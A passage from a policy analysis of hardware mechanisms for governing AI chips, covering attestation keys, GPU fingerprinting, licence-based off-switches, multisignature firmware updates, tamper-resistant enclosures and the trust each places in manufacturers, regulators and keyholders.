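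Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that people with physical access to a server can defeat current trusted execution environments, and in some cases recover the keys that sign attestations. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that such results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. That is a fair defence of the vendors, who never promised to stop these attacks, but it doesn't help a regulator whose scheme depends on protection against them.

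Later tools also exclude physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to properties of large AI models, which is close to what a regulator would want from a claim about chip usage. It assumes that the Nvidia H100 GPU is trustworthy, and puts physical attacks and swapped GPUs out of scope. Anyone using the method to check an untrusted owner would have to provide physical security separately.

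Petrie and Aarne consider deriving the device's key from its enclosure. A physically unclonable function measures small irregularities in a piece of hardware and turns the measurements into a secret key. Here the hardware could be a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall would change the mesh's electrical properties, so the device could no longer reconstruct its key or sign attestations. The enclosure would not need a battery, and the device would not have to store the key in memory while it was off.

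Petrie and Aarne also note that reconstructing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. When the device uses the key, the key passes through wires and temporary storage, where a well-equipped attacker might read it. Some physically unclonable functions can produce many keys, so the device does not have to expose the same one repeatedly, but a device that encrypts its own stored data needs the same key again to decrypt it. They also suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the sensitive wires without first destroying the key.

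A chip that loses its key can no longer prove its identity, but it can still compute. A designer could encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware, so that a chip without its key would be useless. Petrie and Aarne doubt this would hold against sophisticated attackers, who would need to obtain the unencrypted firmware only once to unlock all their chips. A rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

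### Recognising a GPU by its hardware

Tee and Happel instead try to recognise the GPU without any stored key. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and their method runs a program that exposes the differences. Processing units across the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and each records the value it reads. The order in which they reach the counter varies from one GPU to another, so the list of recorded values serves as the fingerprint.

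A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program takes a seed, a number that determines which threads join each race and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU. Before a GPU goes on sale, someone runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. After the sale, a server sends one of those seeds as a challenge, compares the reply with the stored fingerprint, and times the reply.

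The test used 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored reference and the other two for verification. A single verification run matched the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

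These are promising results for a first attempt, but a real system would be thousands of times larger. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy in the paired runs extends down to 98.5 percent. At that rate, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would give 1,500 wrong answers, and the error rate could be higher because a larger pool contains more GPUs that resemble one another. The test always chose the closest match among registered GPUs, so it does not measure how often the method would accept an unregistered one. Tee and Happel also say someone needs to check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

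Security is harder to establish than accuracy. The method fails if an owner can simulate the GPU quickly enough on other hardware, or make the program run faster. Each run takes 2.9 seconds, so running the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds. That is enough time for a signal in optical fibre to travel an extra 2,900 km each way, which is more than the distance between Tokyo and Shanghai. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem and call for repeated rounds of adversarial testing.

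They refer to "trusted servers" but do not say who would run them or hold the reference fingerprints. This choice needs more care than it would with public keys, which anyone may read, because whoever reads the reference fingerprints learns the right answers to future challenges. An owner who obtained them could answer from a cheap computer in Tokyo, just as they could with a copied key. The manufacturer is the obvious holder because it has every GPU before sale, but a leak or a dishonest employee at that one company could then undermine the check for all of them.

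This also rules out the remedy that Petrie and Aarne proposed for public keys, since several states cannot publish their reference fingerprints for outsiders to compare. Each state could instead use its own secret seeds to register every GPU. A weekly challenge for five years requires 260 seeds, and eight reference runs per seed would take about 1.7 hours per GPU. Three states doing this separately would need about five hours in total per GPU, which seems tolerable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The states would still have to trust the equipment that ran the program, or bring their own.

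Even a perfect fingerprint would replace only part of what the device key does, because it identifies the GPU that answered but does not sign a report about the software on that GPU. Fingerprints could therefore restore the location check, but an owner who had extracted the key could still falsify usage claims.

### Revocation and recovery after a leak

Once a verifier learns that somebody has copied a key, it has to stop accepting that key, which is called revocation. Recovery means giving the affected chip an identity that verifiers can trust again. The grades below apply the four-step scale to three governance analyses and, for comparison, to Richardson's draft on devices in general.

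| Dependency | IAPS | Petrie and Aarne | Tee and Happel | Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key provisioning | Named | Named | Assumed | Analysed |
| Manufacturer's root key | Absent | Named | Absent | Analysed |
| Revocation | Absent | Named | Absent | Analysed |
| Recovery after a leak | Absent | Absent | Named | Analysed |

IAPS describes how phone networks check each handset against a list of stolen ones, which is a form of revocation, but never applies the idea to the keys of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne are graded "named" for the root key because they offer an alternative to relying solely on the manufacturer but do not work through what a false entry would do. On revocation, they say that others must learn of tampering so that nobody relies on the chip again, and suggest that each chip regularly send a signal that all is well. They do not describe how a chip would get a new identity.

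Tee and Happel's scheme has no manufacturer's root key, which explains one "absent", but it relies on honest registration before sale. They propose developing many fingerprinting programs for recovery, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces others. That could work, provided someone ran the reserve programs on every GPU before it was sold. Otherwise the server would have no stored answers to compare with the GPU's replies.

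Richardson's draft shows why revocation needs as much scrutiny as the key itself. Authorities often publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked, so anyone who steals the signing key could revoke the identities of legitimate devices. If the authority loses the key, it cannot sign a new list, and every identity becomes invalid when the current list expires. This is a nuisance for a web-connected appliance, but if chips stop working when nobody can verify them, as in IAPS's region locking, one lost key could shut down lawful data centres around the world.

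If an attacker extracts the secret behind a chip's attestation keys, recovery may be impossible without changing the hardware. AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive these keys from a secret root seed and the firmware version. This is meant to give a processor with repaired firmware a new key that the old, vulnerable firmware cannot compute. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that recovered the root seed through software alone, from a processor running outdated firmware. With the seed, an attacker can compute the key for any later version and forge its reports, so updating the firmware does not restore trust in that processor.

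Replacing one compromised chip is affordable, but a cheap way to extract the key from every chip of a given model is a harder problem. If the regulator keeps accepting that model's keys, it will accept forgeries. If it revokes them all, honest owners can no longer prove anything until somebody replaces or refits their chips. That could take years for a model with hundreds of thousands of units in use, and the regulator would need to decide beforehand whether those chips may keep running in the meantime.

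## Licences and firmware updates

To control which chips keep running, a regulator has to make them depend on something that only the regulator can supply. In most proposals this is a signed licence. As with firmware updates, anyone who steals the signing key can issue licences that the chip will accept.

### RAND's two mechanisms

In a January 2024 RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues looked for technical limits that would let manufacturers sell chips that export controls would otherwise ban. The 81-page paper covers two mechanisms, along with attacks that might compromise them and possible protections, according to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

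One mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to keep working. The licence is a small file that permits a limited amount of work, and the chip counts its work until the allowance runs out. The owner can deliver the file by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. Ansari reports that an unlicensed GPU in the RAND version drops to 1 percent of its normal performance, and that Kulp and colleagues compared the idea with Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks features already built into Intel's processors.

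A smuggler would then need a hundred unlicensed GPUs to do the work of one. A lawful owner whose licence is late could probably still find the fault and load a new licence at 1 percent, but not serve customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours a similar compromise, in which a missed check-in restricts a chip's capabilities without immediately shutting it down.

Later designs respond to several of RAND's warnings. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, cites Kulp and colleagues on the danger of attacks that an adversary can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and on tampering with the meter that counts a chip's work. Kulp and colleagues suggested that the chip take several readings and compare them. Petrie adds that a mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, because otherwise an attacker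 could keep trying. The RAND paper also notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, data traffic and power use, and that these counters could be used for metering. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, restricts networking. To train a leading model, thousands of chips have to exchange data very quickly. In a fixed set, each chip has fast connections only to the approved members of its own group, or pod, and a much slower connection to everything else. Ansari traces one possible limit, less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. For comparison, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. Ansari found no analysis of which limit would stop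 the training of leading models and still allow other large computations.

Kulp returned to the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which he co-wrote. An attacker might add unauthorised chips by compromising the component that guarantees the pod's integrity. Data could also reach other chips through the GPU's connection to the server's main processor, though more slowly. Or the attacker might leave the restriction in place and use a training method that needs less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Licensing is less exposed to these methods because it limits the work each chip does, however the chips are connected.

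A pod whose membership can never change cannot replace broken chips. If 5 percent of the chips in a 256-chip pod failed each year, the pod would lose about 13 in its first year. Kulp and his co-authors ask whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips. They also describe an alternative in which a trusted body, such as a regulator, can raise or lower a cap on the number of connected chips. This makes repairs easier, but attackers could try to forge an instruction to raise the cap. It also adds a signing key that must be protected, which a permanently fixed set of chips would not need.

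### A licence enforced by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design is a minimal version of offline licensing for existing chips. He estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could reach chips within a year, including some already sold, while new hardware would take two to four years. He accepted that the firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but thought these might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

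The regulator signs each licence, which specifies a chip, an allowance of clock cycles, and a licence number. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with the right chip identity, a sensible allowance, a valid signature from the regulator, and a number higher than that of any licence already used. If it finds one, it records the number and lets the chip run until the allowance reaches zero. Otherwise the chip does no computation.

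Petrie's example licence allows a quadrillion clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of a current AI chip, that lasts just under eight days. To stop owners from reusing licences, the chip has to record the numbers of used licences in memory that nobody can reset. Petrie suggests the one-way fuses that chips already use to record firmware versions, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used up one bit and 100 were free, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days each. A regulator that stopped issuing licences in an emergency might have to wait that long for the last chips to stop.

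The chip checks each licence against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware and is protected only by the manufacturer's signature. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key can therefore approve firmware that replaces the regulator's key with another. Petrie thinks the manufacturer should probably not decide on licences, because it has a conflict of interest. He suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, sign each one. This would protect against the theft of one regulator's key, but anyone with the manufacturer's key could still replace all of the regulators' keys. Petrie warns that somebody could steal the manufacturer's key or persuade an employee to add a back door, but he proposes multiple signatures only for licences.

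The manufacturer could also approve the wrong firmware by accident. Petrie compares his design with Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which was probably harder to build because it had to recognise a type of workload. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly published a developer driver that removed the limit on one graphics card.

If a signed firmware release has a flaw, an owner can exploit it indefinitely by never installing the repair. Chips reject old firmware by using a version counter that only goes up, but the counter protects a chip only after somebody has advanced it. Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, argues that patching will be harder than for ordinary software because the adversary holds the chips. Petrie would make the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. That may well persuade a cloud company,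 but the warranty condition gives smugglers no reason to update because they have no warranty.

### Thousands of blocks and their authoriser

Firmware licensing also leaves single points at which one successful physical attack could unlock a chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove these points by building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the authoriser, who returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and increases its allowance, which falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

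To use the chip without permission, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case.

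The blocks in Petrie's main design may well all use the same key. The design hardwires the authoriser's "public key(s)" into the circuit, but Petrie does not say how many there should be. If there is only one, a thief who copies the matching private key can license every block on every chip without tampering with any of them. Having thousands of blocks protects against an attacker who targets the chip, but not against one who targets the authoriser.

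Petrie recognises that stealing the private keys would bypass the mechanism completely. He suggests keeping them in dedicated security hardware, requiring several parties to cooperate in using them, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Hardwiring the keys makes it awkward to give each batch its own, since the manufacturer would have to change at least one of the masks used to print the circuits. It also prevents a finished chip from switching to a new key after a theft.

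Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one design or algorithm does not disable them all. Some could use secret keys shared with the authoriser, and others could use long strings of random bits held only by the block and the authoriser. The blocks would then not all depend on one algorithm, but the authoriser would still have to keep a copy of every shared secret, and a thief who stole all the copies could license every block that relies on one.

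Designers could instead hardwire different blocks to require licences from different organisations. If a third of the blocks needed licences from Washington, a third from Beijing and a third from Brussels, stealing one key would not unlock a chip. However, the chip works only if all three groups of blocks do, so any one government could halt it.

Licensing keys are harder to protect than firmware keys because they have to sign so many licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. A manufacturer can lock its firmware key in a safe and take it out a few times a year, but the licensing keys would be in constant use on machines that process outside requests, unless designers find a way to bundle those requests. No official could review individual licences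 at that rate, so even a group of authorisers would consist mostly of automatic systems.

Outages could also be worse than Petrie's countermeasures suggest. If the network fails, he would rely on licences that last for days, and then on satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. But when a chip loses power, each block's allowance resets to zero and the block generates a new random number, which makes its old licence useless. After a storm that cut both power and communications, a data centre could not restart until somebody had carried the requests out and the licences back. His 2024 design reduces this problem because an owner can keep unused licences on site, but an owner who expects to lose permission can also stockpile them.

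### How flexHEG devices accept updates

The guarantee processor in a flexHEG device checks rules that its designers expect to change, so it needs a secure way to accept new ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that it install an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The device holds every party's public key and counts each party's signature only once. Each party has its own private key, so nobody has to assemble a single key from pieces, which would expose the whole key in one place.

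The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system, and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An update can also change who may sign future updates, or how many signers must agree. The parties could therefore replace a keyholder whose key had leaked, which is impossible with keys hardwired into the chip. But an attacker who once obtained enough keys could approve an update that removed all the honest parties, leaving them unable to help reverse it. It would be sensible to require more signatures for changing the signers than for anything else.

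Whether firmware updates can be voluntary depends on their purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, distinguishes international agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets. Voluntary updates are enough for verification, because each attestation shows which rules were in force. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips must follow the new rules, and an owner could avoid them by never installing a voluntary update.

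Petrie and Aarne propose combining updates with licences. Each accelerator would periodically need a new licence, which would specify the oldest version of the rules allowed. The guarantee processor would stop the accelerator if it had gone too long without a licence or if its rules were older than that version. The security module that CNAS proposed would similarly block a chip with out-of-date firmware. In Petrie and Aarne's example, devices need a new licence every three months, so an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this delay, but would create more work for operators and leave less time to recover from an outage.

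For owners who keep their chips off the internet for security, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licences can arrive without anything leaking out. Such a link would not work with Petrie's off-switches, which have to send random numbers out. The guarantee processor would instead rely on its clock, or on a count of its cycles, to determine when a licence had expired. If it counts cycles, an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save the permitted time for later.

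Owners may also fear that the keyholders will turn against them. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which accelerators would always run, though at reduced performance. The keyholders lose most of their power over the chips if the fallback allows too much, and it hardly protects the owners if it allows too little. Worse, nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback version without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who wanted to break the rules would presumably choose to run that version.

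### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five parties hold keys, any three of them can approve an update, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each party over some period, independently of the others. There are 10 ways to choose three parties from five, so the chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 percent. Adding the much smaller chances of compromising four or five brings the total to about 0.12 percent. With a single keyholder, the chance would be 5 percent, so requiring three signatures reduces the risk by a factor of about 43.

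A 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that exposes all five keys at once would raise the total risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1 percent. That is nearly ten times the previous risk, and the shared flaw accounts for about 90 percent of it. If each party halved its individual risk to 2.5 percent, the total would fall only to about 1.0 percent, so the parties would do better to look for shared weaknesses.

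Requiring signatures from several parties for a firmware update could fail in several ways. If all five parties keep their keys in the same model of security hardware, one flaw in that model could expose every key. If three of the keyholders are companies in the same country, their government could compel all three to sign. The parties could also make the same honest mistake. For example, if they all relied on one audit that missed a back door, all five would sign the harmful update. And if the code that counts signatures on each device had a flaw, an attacker might not need the keyholders at all.

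Requiring three signatures also makes it possible to block updates. If three of the five keyholders are missing, no update can pass, just as losing three pieces of a split root key destroys the key. The table assumes that each party also has an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable, and it leaves out shared flaws.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker can approve an update | Missing parties that block every update | Chance of a blockage |
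|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

Unanimity gives the best protection against forgery, but with these figures there is nearly a one in four chance that the parties cannot approve anything, including an urgent repair. Parties could also withhold their signatures deliberately. For example, three states that had learned to exploit a flaw could refuse to sign the update that fixes it.

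The consequences of a blockage depend on who issues the licences. If licences need the same three signatures, every accelerator in the three-month example will have stopped within three months. If a separate body issues them, the accelerators can keep running under the old rules, including any flaws in them. The two remaining parties cannot replace the three missing ones, because changing the list of signers is itself an update. The group would have to replace the first party to disappear while it still had enough members to sign an update. Ansari lists how to handle unresponsive signatories as an open question for a similar scheme, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts.

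### How far the analyses cover the licence issuer

Petrie's two papers examine different ways in which a licence issuer can fail. The table grades them on the four-step scale.

| Dependency | Firmware licensing (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence issuer | Named | Named |
| Issuer's signing key | Analysed | Analysed |
| Compelled or mistaken approvals | Named | Assumed |
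| Outages | Assumed | Analysed |
| Key replacement | Absent | Absent |

Petrie's 2024 paper does not specify who issues licences. In 2025 he mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates, but treats how the issuer makes its decisions as out of scope. This is reasonable for papers about circuits and firmware, although neither covers a regulator who issues licences to the wrong people. Petrie comes closer in 2024, when he notes that smugglers would have to submit false applications and lets the manufacturer distribute licences without being able to approve one by accident. In the 2025 design, the blocks accept any correctly signed licence, and Petrie does not consider whether somebody might have deceived or coerced the signer.

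Petrie's treatment of outages improved between the two papers. In 2024 he suggested storing several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but he did not consider what would happen if the issuer broke down. The 2025 paper covers both a network failure and the destruction of the keys. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that somebody could steal.

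Neither paper explains how a chip would change to a new licensing key after the old one was stolen. In the 2024 design, a firmware update could deliver a new key if the manufacturer signed the update and the owner installed it. An update could not replace a hardwired key. The regulator could shut down its own licensing servers, but the thief could keep licensing every chip that accepted the stolen key for as long as the chip lasted.

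## Tamper-resistant enclosures and guarantee processors

Licences and signed updates restrict an owner only as long as the owner cannot remove or bypass the part of the device that checks them. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor checks them, and an enclosure protects it from physical tampering.

### Inside the device

The enclosure also holds the AI chip and its memory. When the owner starts a job, the guarantee processor checks it against the rules before the AI chip runs it. Afterwards, the guarantee processor can sign a statement that the job met the rules and encrypt any results going to another device. Sensors monitor the enclosure throughout, and a separate circuit responds if they detect an intrusion.

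The guarantee processor can be far smaller than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units. It could recompute a random sample of results to check that the chip had done the work its owner declared. If it rechecked one operation in 192, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching an owner who had falsified 1,000 operations, but only a 5 percent chance of catching one who had falsified ten.

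A small processor is easier to audit, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Reusing an existing component would be quicker, and Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, some with full access to the GPU's memory. But outsiders cannot easily check a proprietary design. A server-management module would be easier to replace, but the workload's data do not pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers should start with the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster.

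### The interlock

In flexHEG terminology, an interlock is a component on the data path. Ideally, data can enter or leave the AI chip only through the interlock. The guarantee processor can then record or block whatever passes without relying on the chip's own reports about its work. Designers can also add an interlock to a new kind of chip without knowing much about its internals.

The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for Nvidia's H100, assuming that the interlock encrypts everything:

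| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Share of the H100's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| On the fast links between neighbouring GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| On the connection to the server and wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption hardware could reduce this overhead. The network controller has the lightest load but gives the guarantee processor the least information. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over fast links that bypass the network controllers. An interlock in those controllers could monitor what leaves the rack for the rest of the cluster, but not how the GPUs inside divide up a computation.

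To fill this gap, the guarantee processor could read the GPU's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify these readings, because they travel through several other components. In April 2025, Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which protects the owner's data, also blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory this way, so it would have had to change first. The version that companies could add to existing servers therefore still requires some trust in the surrounding hardware, which the ideal interlock was supposed to make unnecessary.

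### Three kinds of enclosure

An enclosure can preserve evidence of a break-in, respond to the break-in, or hold a key that the break-in destroys. According to the flexHEG proposal, each approach has weaknesses.

| Enclosure | Effect of a break-in | Admitted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves traces for an inspector | Works only where inspectors have access; does not stop misuse in the meantime; people have reportedly defeated some older seals |
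| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger the erasure of keys or the destruction of the chip | Needs constant power; can react to false alarms; some sensors have had little testing |
| Key-destroying | Changes the enclosure's electrical properties, so the device cannot rebuild its key | May react too slowly; exposes the key during use; may not stop the chip from computing |

A tamper-evident enclosure can be fairly simple. Inspectors of nuclear material already use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centres have cameras too. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that an owner could break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed. They recommend building tamper-evident enclosures first, and estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years.

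Tamper-responsive enclosures must detect an attack as it happens. In one design, a fine conductor winds through the wall while a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the wall. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, though its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden changes in temperature. Ideally, several sensors could trigger the response independently, so that disabling one would not prevent it.

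Once the device detects tampering, it has to disable the chip before the attacker can stop it. Manufacturers could add capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, which wouldn't require redesigning it. Antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently, could disable circuits all over the chip, but designers would have to build them in from the start. Nanothermite, a reactive material, would burn the chip from its surface. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues wanted more research on whether attackers could repair antifuses quickly with automated equipment, and warned that a badly designed nanothermite system might be a safety hazard.

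The sensors also need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disable them by unplugging the device. In the interim report's design, battery failure would also trigger the response. This would prevent an attacker from defeating the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down, but it could destroy a lawful owner's spare chips if they spent too long in a warehouse.

Key-destroying enclosures avoid this problem by deriving the key from the wall itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, mostly academic hardware-security researchers, offers a partial remedy for the slow reaction. Once the device has rebuilt its key, the same circuit can monitor the wall and delete the key if anyone breaks in. While the device is off, it holds no key to steal. This combination looks better than either method alone, although a chip without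 its key may still be able to compute.

On the public evidence, Petrie and Aarne consider the best enclosures very difficult to defeat, but they conclude that nation-state attackers can likely do it. They could not estimate what each additional device would cost such an attacker. That cost determines whether a state could afford to unlock ten thousand chips or only a handful.

There is little public evidence of how well tamper-resistant enclosures withstand attack. An April 2025 count found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, partly because secrecy makes attacks harder, and an intelligence service that found a weakness would presumably keep it secret. FlexHEG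 is meant to have a design that rival states can inspect, so its builders may have to give up some of the secrecy that protects today's best enclosures.

### Getting 1,200 watts out

Nvidia's B200 chip produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. The enclosure has to let that heat escape while keeping out tools that could be used to tamper with the chip.

One option is to run the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 2 cm copper wall carrying 700 watts from an 820 mm² chip would be 42°C hotter on the inside than the outside. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C. By the same formula, 1,200 watts would produce a 73°C difference across the same area, though the B200 spreads its heat over a larger area. The calculation assumes solid copper. Sensor wires need insulation, which usually conducts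 heat poorly, so a real layer would have to be much thinner.

The enclosure could instead surround both the chip and its cooler. Air cooling then requires holes in the wall, and Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metallised foam that lets air through but blocks straight tools. Radio sensors would detect changes to the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could cross the wall, or a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside. The closed loop leaves fewer openings for an attacker, but it probably puts a pump and coolant inside a box that nobody is supposed to open. Heat can also disturb the sensors, which would need calibration for a much hotter chip than those in today's certified enclosures.

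### Who may open and reseal a device?

Large clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Even if all 466 were unexpected, confirmed hardware issues caused at most 363 of them, or about seven a day.

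At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 42 hardware faults a day. Many would need only a restart or work on a cable outside the enclosure. If one in ten required internal access, technicians would have to open about four devices a day.

If each enclosure holds only one chip, staff don't have to open enclosures on site. According to the interim report, they could replace a faulty accelerator just as they do now. But an owner could report a working chip as broken and take it to a laboratory, so someone would have to confirm that each discarded device reached an approved repair centre or a shredder.

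Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But a rack of 72 GPUs would have up to 11 hardware faults a year at the rate seen in Llama 3's training, and an attacker who got into a rack-sized enclosure would reach all 72 chips. Petrie and Aarne prefer permanently sealed enclosures with enough spare chips inside to cover a few failures. This suits the NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, better than Google's AI chips, which form a grid where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. The network-controller interlock complicates the choice of enclosure size because it works best with a whole rack in one enclosure, while repairs are easier with one chip per enclosure.

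If a repairer has to open a device, the procedure depends on the type of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure needs a new seal and a record of who applied it. A tamper-responsive one needs a way to switch off the sensors, and whoever controls that switch can defeat the enclosure. Opening a key-destroying enclosure destroys the key, so an authority would have to check that nobody had altered the contents and register a new key. In every case, a dishonest repairer could alter the device and then certify it as sound.

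Petrie and Aarne leave the question of who should do this work to a future project, which would try to reduce maintenance and prevent owners from passing off tampering as repairs. The owner's technicians would be cheapest, but the owner is the one suspected of cheating. A rival state may not trust the manufacturer's engineers, even though they know the hardware best. The most plausible arrangement is probably to pair a technician from the owner with one from the inspecting body. Four openings a day would keep the pair busy but be manageable, though the inspecting body would need staff at every large site.

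False alarms would add to the repairs. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a tiny error rate per chip can cause trouble in a large cluster. If each device had one false alarm per century, 100,000 devices would have 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year. This would put pressure on manufacturers to make the sensors less sensitive, and therefore easier to evade.

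### Rules that misclassify a workload

A guarantee processor can work as intended and still approve a forbidden job, because its rules have to recognise the job from what the chip does. One approach is to classify jobs by typical patterns in power use, memory and communication. An attacker who does not mind discovery can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. A covert attacker risks being caught later, because the processor keeps logs and a later version of the rules might expose the deception. This deterrent works best if the classifier is secret, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it secret from a state. Some treaties would require the parties to publish it anyway.

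A more exact approach is to record which operations the chips perform and how data move between them. Petrie and Aarne apply this to a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Each device lists every device that contributed to the data it holds, with an operation count for each. It sends this list with its results, and the recipient keeps the higher count wherever two lists differ.

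A single running total would be simpler but would count some operations twice. If device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. With only one total, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. A rule based on this inflated count could halt lawful training runs.

The opposite error would be to allow a training run that exceeds the limit. A developer could stop a run just below the limit and feed its results into a second run as ordinary training data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the developer wait before using it. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. The auditor would be another party that has to be trusted, and an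 auditor who checks only random samples could miss results hidden in a small part of a huge dataset.

Some policy goals cannot be turned into rules for a chip. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them, so the device could not distinguish the two uses even with a better enclosure or more careful programming.

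### One compromised device, many exposed keys

Compromising one flexHEG device also exposes the session keys of every device that sends data to it, because each sender uses one key for all its recipients. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, and a single key lets the sender encrypt the data only once. But an attacker who compromises a device that receives data from 1,000 others can read what those 1,000 devices send to any of their recipients, or forge messages in their names, without touching their enclosures. A separate key for each pair of devices would limit the damage to messages sent to or from the compromised device.

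Network switches may be even better targets. Some switches combine results from many GPUs as the data pass through, so Petrie and Aarne say these switches would also have to be flexHEG devices that can decrypt the data. A compromised switch could then expose the keys of every GPU whose results it combines.

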